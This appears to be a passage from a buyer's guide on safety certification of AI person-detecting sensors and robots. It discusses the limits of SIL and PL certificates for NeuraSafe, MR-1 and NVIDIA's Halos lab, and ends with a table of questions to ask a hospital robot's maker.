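At least one camera that detects people with AI already has a safety certificate. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the company's NeuraSafe sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor monitors a zone around a machine, such as a press or a robot cell, and stops the machine when somebody enters. Invanta claims NeuraSafe is the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world.

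SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a function in frequent use, ten times the limit assumed for the corridor robot. If that limit included missed people, at 20 encounters an hour it would allow one miss in 2 million, and proving that rate would take 6 million encounters without a miss. The announcement doesn't give the miss rate, the test conditions or the name of the body that issued the certificate. The certificate is still a step forward, because it suggests that an assessor has accepted AI in a safety function. It doesn't show that the same software would work on a walking robot that meets patients, and a buyer would need to see the certificate's conditions to know whether it covers someone lying on the floor.

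A robot arm that doesn't need to recognise people has a more demanding certificate. Mantis Robotics (2026) report that the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS has certified their MR-1 arm, with all its safety functions at PL d. The arm measures the distance to nearby moving objects and adjusts its speed. The company presents this as a foundation for safe humanoids, but the certificate covers an arm, which doesn't have to balance when it stops.

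NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks how partners build NVIDIA's safety technology into their vehicles and robots. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has assessed the lab's competence and procedures and accredited it to carry out inspections. This accreditation doesn't certify the products that the lab inspects, and NVIDIA has an interest in seeing products built on its own chips succeed. A favourable inspection is useful evidence that a maker has connected the parts properly, but the hospital still needs the miss rate of the finished robot.

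### Questions for the maker

A buyer can ask the following questions without seeing any of the maker's software.

| Question | Answer that should worry you | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What does the robot do when the recogniser reports nobody? | "It speeds up, because the area is clear." | One missed person removes the protection |
| How many people did it miss, and in how many encounters? | "It's 99% accurate." | This is probably a figure for single images |
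| How many different people did you test it with? | "We used two million images." | They may all show the same 50 employees |
| How did it do with wheelchair users, children and people on the floor? | "Our data are very diverse." | There may be no separate results |
| How do you know when it has missed someone? | "We check the robot's log." | The log doesn't show people it never detected |
| What exactly does the certificate cover? | "The computer is SIL 3 capable." | The computer can work perfectly while the classifier is wrong |
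| What are the limits of use? | "Normal conditions." | Night lighting or a crouching patient may fall outside them |
| What is the longest time from a person appearing to the robot standing still? | "About half a second on average." | The separation distance depends on the slowest stop |
| How often does a stop end in a fall? | "It has never fallen in a demonstration." | A few dozen stops can't reveal a rare fall |
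| What happens if a camera fails or the recogniser is unsure? | "It carries on with its last instruction." | That instruction may have been to walk |
| How often does it stop for nobody, and how often do staff switch the protection off? | "We don't record that." | The safeguard may be off when somebody needs it |
| What do you test again after a software update? | "Only the parts we changed." | A small change can affect which people it misses |
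| What protects a person whom it doesn't recognise? | "It recognises everyone." | There may be no other protection |
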